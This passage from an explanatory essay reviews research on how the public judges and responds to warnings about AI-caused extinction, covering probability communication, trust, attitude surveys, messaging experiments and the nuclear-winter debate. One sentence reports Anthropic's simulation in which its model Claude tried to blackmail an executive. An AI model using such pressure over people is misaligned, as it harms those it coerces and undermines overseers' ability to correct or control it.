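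There is a good case for this secrecy, because a published method would help attackers before everyone else could replace the weak systems. But outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are, and official statements have not settled the question. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices that the government issued on 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) described "a significant threat". In the other, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

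The public had much more information in July of that year, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The companies could perhaps prove the December findings by solving a challenge set by an outsider, which would keep the method secret but still reveal which system was weak.

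Both companies are moving their own systems to the newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. This is some evidence for their claims, because the move is expensive and shows that they take the weaknesses seriously. People outside the companies still have to trust them about the details.

Secrecy can also distort the evidence that reaches the public. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and approved its release. A board would probably find it harder to approve publication if a trial had shown that beginners could easily make viruses with AI. If alarming results are more likely to stay secret than reassuring ones, the published record will make the technology look safer than it is.

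## Experiments on how people judge small probabilities and human extinction

Most people hear about catastrophic risk as a probability, such as 5 per cent this century, or as a word, such as "unlikely". Psychologists have tested how readers understand both, mostly using examples from chemical plants, climate reports and official statistics. A few have asked people directly about human extinction.

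### Telling tiny risks apart

People have trouble distinguishing small probabilities when they have nothing to compare them to. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones based on the stated probability of a serious accident. When each person saw only one figure, the average premium people would pay for insurance was about the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, although the highest risk was a hundred times the lowest.

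The researchers also compared the plants with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, including comparisons that evoke their own feelings about risk. They explain this with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's concept of *evaluability*. A number means little to people who don't know what would count as high or low.

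People respond less to the difference between two risks than one might hope, even when they see the two together. In another study, people were willing to pay only 20 per cent more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries.

Some people treat a small risk as no risk. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes insurance experiments in which many people bid nothing for cover. But people can also overreact to a small risk if it frightens them. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people given a vivid description of a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove the risk when it was ten times as large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that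 when the probability of a loss was vague, making it 1,000 times larger hardly changed what people would pay for insurance, while how worried they were mattered much more. People could therefore respond to a warning about a small chance of extinction with either indifference or alarm, and the exact probability may have little effect on which.

People take a risk more seriously when its probability is given over a longer period. According to *High Stakes Decision Making*, managers are far more likely to worry about an earthquake if told that the chance is 1 in 4 over the 25-year life of a plant than if told that it is 1 in 100 each year. Similarly, a steady risk of 1 in 2,000 a year comes to about 5 per cent over a century. Both figures describe the same danger, so a writer's choice between them affects how worried readers will be. For AI, the yearly figure could mislead because the risk may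 not be spread evenly over the century.

### What "very unlikely" means to readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, expresses probabilities in words with fixed numerical meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested the IPCC's probability terms on 223 people from the University of Illinois community. Each person read 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability that the authors could have meant. Among people who saw only the words, 3 per cent gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's range. Among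 people who could open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time, only 6 per cent did.

Budescu and other colleagues then ran a larger experiment in 24 countries, with almost 11,000 valid responses. They randomly assigned people to read the sentences either with the IPCC's table or with the numbers printed beside each probability word. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, writes that people in every sample took the words to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, says that the great majority put "very likely" at around 70 per cent. Adding the numbers raised the share of correct readings from 27 to 40 per cent, according to FERN's news report *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

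Most readings were still wrong even when people could see the numbers. Some people may have given their own estimate of how likely the claim was, since Americans' answers varied with their ideology. Budescu also blames the IPCC's definitions. When he and others based new definitions on how Americans use the words, about 40 per cent of British and Australian readings matched them, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's.

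If the same holds for AI, many readers will assume a higher figure when a scientist calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 5 per cent. Words also hide disagreements between experts. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent. It would include both the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI and Thorstad's 1 in 5 million for an AI catastrophe, although the first is 19,000 times the second.

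### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may hesitate to say how unsure they are about a number, for fear that readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. One text cited an official report that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some participants read only that figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

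In the first experiment, trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55 (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person). Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range and fell slightly with the verbal statement. The researchers also added a range to an unemployment figure in a live BBC News article and found no loss of trust among the 1,531 readers who answered their questions.

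These were all facts about the present, which someone could in principle check. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, included a forecast. In May 2020 they told some British participants to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week, and gave some of them a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. But Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which giving a range for predicted COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists.

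An average can also hide opposite reactions. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research on environmental health risks in which between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

On this evidence, experts should give a range when they have one instead of just saying that nobody can be sure. The finding may not hold for AI, though. The top of the COVID-19 range was about three times the bottom, whereas the highest estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report was nearly four million times the lowest. Much of the doubt about AI also concerns whether any method for producing such a number works, and these experiments tested only uncertainty about the number itself.

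### Whether extinction is in a class of its own

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. But he saw a greater difference between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's future.

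Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Participants ranked no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills 100 per cent. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and these people then said which of the two gaps was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the gap between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. They randomly assigned people to five versions of the question:

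| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Basic version with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, it goes on to a long and near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

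Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel so strongly for the victims. The results from the zebra version support this, as do the British results from the sterility version, but the sterility version's effect in America was not statistically significant. The researchers also think people overlook the long-term consequences unless reminded of them.

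The share also rises when everyone in the British sample is counted, from 19 per cent in the basic version to 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent with the near-perfect future. This matters because the second question went only to people who had given the expected ranking, and each version could have left out different people. The full-sample figures show that this alone doesn't explain the difference between versions.

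A bigger problem is that the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, since it told people to consider the long term and then explained that only extinction would rule out a future. Even so, half of the British participants who saw it and answered the second question did not find extinction uniquely bad. The version with a near-perfect future changes the stakes as well as drawing attention to them. Its results show that people care how good the future would be, but they could still have meant what they said in the basic version.

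The researchers also surveyed people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the basic version of the second question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field rests on views few other people share. But someone can consider a disaster that kills 80 per cent of humanity almost as bad as extinction and still strongly want to prevent both.

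### How likely extinction must be to come first

Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely human extinction is this century and how likely it would need to be to deserve society's very highest priority. The median American estimate was 5 per cent, while the median threshold among 185 Americans in 2022 was 30 per cent. Among 143 people in China the following year, the median estimate was 15 per cent and the median threshold was 40 per cent.

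About 71 per cent of the Americans estimated a lower probability of extinction than they required for preventing it to come first. At most 29 per cent should therefore have agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but 63 per cent did. At least a third of the sample contradicted themselves, perhaps because they took "very highest priority" to mean "very important" when they had no other issue to compare it with. The median American thought the world should devote 11 per cent of its income to reducing extinction risks, and guessed that it now devotes 2 per cent.

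In a second study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8. Extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3, ahead of only transport and car crashes. Healthcare came first, with an average of 2.6, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The ranks people gave extinction varied more than random ranks would have (a standard deviation of 2.73, against 2.29), so many people must have placed it near the top and many near the bottom.

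The next two studies were experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. All participants then answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth. The researchers hoped that thinking about the city first would make the greater scale of extinction obvious.

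In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value. They learned to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. About 85 per cent solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told them to use the method in the rest of the survey.

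In both experiments, participants indicated their priorities by dividing limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction).

| | No city question | City question | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability required for top priority | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
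| People who required more than they estimated | 75% | 63% | 61% | 77% |
| Average priority of extinction | 0.54 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The city question halved the probability people required but did not significantly change their priorities. The lesson had no significant effect on either, but it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent, so more of them gave an estimate below the probability they required.

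Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, whatever they believe about the probabilities, but their results don't establish this. The city question raised the share of people whose estimate met their own requirement by only about 12 percentage points. If each of those additional people had moved one point up the scale and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by 0.12. It rose by 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.18, which is consistent with both no effect and the modest effect we should expect. In the other experiment, the fall in people's estimates may have cancelled out any extra weight the lesson led them to give the stakes.

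The averages also differed between the experiments by 1.2 points, much more than any effect within either one. In January 2023 participants leaned towards preventing extinction, and in March a different group from the same recruitment site leaned towards the current issues. Perhaps the January group gave extinction more weight because they had just imagined everyone on Earth dying. If changing the preceding questions can shift answers this much, people's priorities are not very fixed.

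### Whether people merely lack the numbers

These studies give little support to the idea that people would put preventing extinction first if they knew how likely experts thought it was and could weigh the odds against the stakes. The median American already puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, the same figure AI researchers gave for extinction from AI, and teaching people to combine odds with stakes made no measurable difference.

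In a separate experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates who answered in the form "1 in X" put the risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. If the lower answers are closer to what people believe, the experts' median estimate would startle them.

People can also rank extinction low without making a mistake. Over 90 per cent of the Americans in the first study thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but the researchers didn't ask how much. If the risk is 5 per cent, a programme that removed a hundredth of it would save about 4 million lives on average, while one that removed a millionth would save about 400. Someone who expects the second result could sensibly prefer to spend the money on hospitals.

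Others may think that we owe more to people who are suffering now than to people who may never exist. About three in ten respondents did not call extinction bad, and most of them said it would be neither good nor bad. Self-interest could also matter, because a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else for free, so its voters may prefer to wait for others to pay.

Some people may reject expected value as a guide to action and put help that is certain to do good ahead of reducing a small chance of a vast loss. This is also a natural response to Pascal's mugging. The position is respectable when the chance is one in a billion, but harder to defend at 1 in 20. Not every alternative to expected value favours the hospitals, either. Theories that allow for risk aversion usually give the worst outcomes extra weight, which would make preventing extinction a higher priority.

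### Four psychological explanations

*Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to respond too little to the size of a problem. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes an experiment in which separate groups judged the value of airport safety equipment. People valued equipment that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives more highly than equipment that would save all 150, probably because 98 per cent sounds nearly perfect, while 150 lives is hard to judge without a comparison.

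This explanation has the best support of the four in the case of extinction, though the support is indirect. The world has about 8,200 times as many people as a city of one million. Someone who cared only about expected deaths, and would make saving the city the top priority at a 20 per cent risk, would do the same for the whole world at a risk of about 1 in 41,000. Even after people had considered the city, the median risk they required for the world was 9.5 per cent. Part of that gap could arise because people rarely give answers far below 1 per cent on a percentage scale. But asking about the city halved the requirement, which suggests that many people had not fully taken in the difference in scale.

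*Availability* means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It could explain why people build on a flood plain once memories of the last flood have faded. Schubert and colleagues note that others have blamed it for the neglect of new kinds of catastrophe. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so availability might lead people to think it almost impossible. But when asked for a percentage, about three-quarters of Americans gave extinction this century at least a 1 per cent chance, perhaps because films and the recent pandemic supply examples of a sort. The much lower "1 in X" answers would fit better, so the case for availability depends on which answers we believe.

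People with *exponential growth bias* underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three. Someone who expects every four months to add only as much as the first four did would predict 4 times and 10 times. Laboratory experiments since the 1970s have found such errors, and they could matter for AI because METR's time horizons have recently doubled about that fast. But neither of the extinction studies tested the bias. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did underestimate progress in AI, but possibly for many other reasons, and people who expect faster progress do not necessarily expect disaster.

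The remaining suggestion is that people avoid thinking about extinction because it reminds them of their own death. It draws on *terror management theory*, which holds that people defend themselves against the thought of dying by clinging to their culture and self-esteem. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results. *High Stakes Decision Making* does report that people facing life-and-death choices often say they would rather not think about them. But the respondents in Coleman and colleagues' surveys mostly called extinction bad, thought it could happen within a century and wanted more money spent on preventing it. If people strongly avoided the subject, at least some of those answers should have been rarer, although filling in an anonymous survey takes much less courage than dwelling on the subject afterwards.

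## Experiments on messages about AI risk

The surveys about extinction mostly recorded what people already thought, but other researchers have measured the effect of giving people a message about AI, such as a headline, an article or a talk. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an early test from 2021, some Americans read a single sentence warning that AI could end humanity, and others read one about how it could improve lives. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent after the warning, 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence and 58 per cent with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Later experiments used longer and more realistic messages, some of which changed people's views more.

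### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of AI causing human extinction draws concern away from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

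The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how much impact they would have.

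The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a change at least that large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values here are adjusted for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four results would be significant by chance even if no headline had any effect.

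| What people rated | Scale | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If the extinction headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance. The June experiment did not replicate this result. Judging by its p-value, the June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so it is inconsistent with a drop as large as May's. But half of the May participants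 were British and none of the June participants were, so the headlines could still have distracted British readers. Even if the true effect is halfway between the two results, the drop is only about 0.16 points.

In June, people in every group, including those who had read about extinction, also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

These results are good evidence about what individuals think shortly after seeing headlines, but much weaker evidence about newspapers, legislatures and funders, which critics of extinction warnings also worry about. A person can raise one rating without lowering another, but an institution has limited time and money. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If extinction warnings persuade it to devote four of them to extinction, only six are left for bias, fraud and lost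 jobs, even if every member is as worried about those as before. But the warnings might also persuade the committee to hold 20 hearings. If eight of those were about extinction, 12 would be left for present harms, two more than before. Asking readers for their opinions can't show which of these happens.

Events in late 2023, after months of prominent warnings about extinction, give mixed evidence on whether such warnings distract from present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain, however, three of the four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers. Neither case shows what governments would have done without the warnings. Hoes makes a more careful claim than the paper's title. She says in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people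 less alert to present problems.

### How far a long text or a talk can move people

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes how people see it. The wording made little or no immediate difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three alarming texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

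Hou and colleagues analysed the answers of 97 people who read the Doomsday packet and passed a reading test. On five-point scales, the readers' average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The researchers report these results as *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The fall in confidence was about 37 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. For the view of AI's effect on society, the factor was over 147,000.

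Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell slightly after people read about that danger, a change Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive. But they asked different questions before and after the reading. One of the earlier statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is hard to deny, while one of the later ones was that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement would probably have fallen whatever people had read.

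The other participants make a useful comparison, because Hou and colleagues randomly assigned them to four packets of neutral articles about AI:

| Average change | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans could lose control | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

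Agreement about losing control fell in all five groups, but least among those who read the Doomsday packet. The packet may therefore have increased this fear after all, although Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison. Its other two effects also look somewhat larger when compared with the neutral packets than in the before-and-after figures. The packet did not noticeably change people's views on whether AI will replace human workers.

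Views also shifted in the same direction among the audience at the Harvard talk in March 2026, but the cause is harder to identify. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about his book's argument. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

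People chose their estimates from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, so the shift in the median was a move of only one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer before and after the talk. The talk had most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to establish that experts reacted differently.

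The event had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the talk. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high probability may also feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the survey before the talk, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The Harvard figures are best read as describing one interested audience. The reading experiment is better evidence that a warning itself can change minds, because the people who read it were chosen at random.

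### Fear, hope and individual victims

One experiment compared tones that campaigners could use when writing about AI risk. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who published a summary of the dissertation under that name alone, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

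The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Among those who read the frightening article, 9 per cent gave the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Each group had about 300 people, so the difference was roughly 20 people. The frightening article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, but people found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear on their risk ratings.

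All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer one of them. An automatically generated summary on the forum where Johanna posted the results nevertheless concluded that hope works best. Johanna suggests that the hopeful article did well because it made regulation seem more likely to work. This is plausible, since people have little reason to support a measure they expect to fail, but the experiment did not vary the belief that regulation would work separately from the rest of the article, so some other difference could explain the result.

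The study used only one article for each tone, so tone may not have caused the difference. The frightening article might have had a better example or a clearer argument. Johanna also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses and struggling to choose the right statistical methods. The finding that any of the articles raised support for regulation is therefore more reliable than the ranking of fear, hope and the mixture.

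A warning might also be more effective if it describes one person affected by the danger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment on this with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. Each person read one short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions described an individual victim and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

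Every story increased concern, and those with individual victims increased it slightly more. The difference was statistically significant but was only 0.06 points, which would be tiny on any ordinary rating scale. This fits Lee and Feeley's 2016 analysis of 41 earlier results, which found only a weak *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to respond more to one person than to a statistic.

The team explains the difference by vividness, but it describes the stories about individuals as more vivid in the text of its report and less vivid in a figure caption. The statistical results support the text. The team estimates that reading statistics instead of a victim's story lowered concern by 0.04 points through its effect on vividness. If more vivid stories make people more worried, the statistical stories must have been less vivid. The caption could be right only if vividness made people less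 worried, which would undermine the team's advice to be vivid. The analysis and the caption also use different codes for the two kinds of story, so somebody may have swapped the labels. Anyone relying on the result should check it against the original data.

The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only invented one. The others came from news reports, so writers can make a danger vivid before it has happened. But one person's poisoning is much easier to describe than the death of everyone. Readers also can't learn from one victim's story how likely the event is or how many others it would harm.

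### Extinction against jobs and children

All these experiments measured whether a message changed people's views. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked instead which message would do most to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wrote three messages on each theme and kept all 18 similar in length.

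The experiment used *maximum difference scaling*. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so a respondent typically saw each message three or four times. The simplest score is the percentage of times people picked a message as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst, so a message with 40% and 15% scores +25. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every message very important.

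Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results section it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction came last because it is abstract, distant and outside anyone's experience, so people can't connect it with their own lives. They also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and avoid thinking about death. However, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, and people in focus groups on children kept bringing up teenagers' suicides. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms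 affects how people respond to AI risk.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harms, and it makes sense to act first on the danger one expects. People may also find it easier to imagine what a politician could do about jobs or children. Asking people to choose between messages can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to vary one feature at a time, for example by describing extinction as distant in one message and as possible within five years in another.

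The ranking also doesn't measure how well any message works on its own. Each question produces one best and one worst choice, so some theme has to come last even if all six are effective. Suppose 5 per cent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 30 per cent after a message about extinction and 32 per cent after one about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs but still be very effective. If the figures were 5, 5.1 and 5.2 per cent, the ranking would be the same, but both messages would have almost no effect.

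Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their method does not support a claim that strong. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely linked the threat to their own work to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore win the comparison without getting many people to contact a politician.

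Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and the paper argues for a campaign built on everyday harms. They chose the themes and wrote the messages, so stronger messages about extinction might have done better. But they also believe that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, and it would have been convenient for them if it had been the most popular message.

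### Persuading people and getting them to act

Warnings about catastrophe changed people's minds in several experiments, yet came last when people chose what would make them act. These results can both be true because a message can make people take a danger more seriously without making it their main concern. Someone might rate the danger to jobs at 8 out of 10 and the danger of extinction at 4. If an article raises the second rating to 5, it has changed that person's mind about extinction, but jobs will still seem the better reason to sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi found roughly this pattern. Extinction headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, but people still thought immediate harms more likely.

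The experiments also differed in what they compared messages with. Johanna found that articles about catastrophe raised support for regulation compared with no article. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs and children. Messages about extinction could be more effective than no message but less effective than messages about children.

The best message also depends on what a campaigner wants people to support. A parent who signs a petition for safer chatbots has not asked for limits on systems more capable than humans. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that safety tests and audits meant to protect children would also help prevent catastrophes, but they accept that such a campaign could achieve no more than something like age limits for chatbots. A less popular message about extinction could be more useful if it wins support for the policy the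 campaigner wants.

Almost none of this research measured whether people took action. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition, but their main article gives no result for it. Johanna asked whether people intended to look for more information or talk to someone about the risks within six months. These intentions increased slightly after both the frightening and the hopeful article, but nobody checked whether people acted on them. Ward's team measured concern, and the Harvard survey measured beliefs and priorities. Hou and colleagues had people write a description of a chat with an AI system, but only to see how human they made the system sound.

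Trippenbach and colleagues cite one piece of evidence about behaviour outside surveys. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose when suicides linked to chatbots were in the news. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings. But searching takes little effort, and search figures don't measure whether people went on to do anything. The difference may also reflect heavier or longer news coverage of the suicides than of the extinction warnings.

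None of the experiments showed that a change lasted, because researchers questioned people in the same session as the message and did not report following up weeks later. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure change, since they had each person choose between messages. People who read a frightening article might forget it within days, or they might notice later stories about AI and grow more worried, and the existing results are consistent with both.

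A better test would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs or children, or to read nothing, then offer everyone the same real petition and question them again a month later. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share who sign from 10 per cent without a message to 12 per cent with one. The four groups would total over 15,000 people, more than all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined.

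## How three warnings were received: nuclear winter, the Large Hadron Collider and AI

The experiments on messages about AI lasted minutes, and nobody disputed the messages while participants read them. Real warnings reach people through newspapers and television, opponents dispute them, and later events may support or weaken them. Carl Sagan's warning about nuclear winter, the scare over the Large Hadron Collider and the recent warnings about AI all concerned the death of most or all of humanity. Scientists raised the alarm about nuclear winter and AI, but most scientists tried to calm fears about the collider.

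### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the *Science* paper that made nuclear winter famous. They calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, a small part of the world's arsenals, could have severe effects if used on cities. In a companion paper, Sagan and 19 other scientists wrote that human extinction could not be excluded.

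Sagan, an astronomer known for the television series *Cosmos*, publicised the results almost eight weeks before the paper came out. Around 100 scientists had gone over them at a private meeting that April. On 30 October he described them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across America. In November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and Sagan took part in the discussion broadcast after it. He also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the threshold for a climatic catastrophe lay very roughly between 500 and 2,000 warheads. He wanted the superpowers, which had tens of thousands, to cut their arsenals below that threshold.

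Some colleagues thought he had gone to the public too early and with too much confidence. The numbers did have a weakness, because the team's model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds and no ocean heat. The paper itself warned that the real cooling could be about 30 per cent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 per cent smaller on coasts. A calculated drop of 35°C would then be about 25°C inland and 10°C by the sea.

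In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported, also in *Foreign Affairs*, that a three-dimensional model produced much milder and shorter cooling, more like autumn than winter. They judged the apocalyptic version extremely improbable but still thought that moderate cooling could ruin harvests. The critic Russell Seitz went much further that year in the *Wall Street Journal*, under the headline "The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'", and treated the whole episode as politics presented as science.

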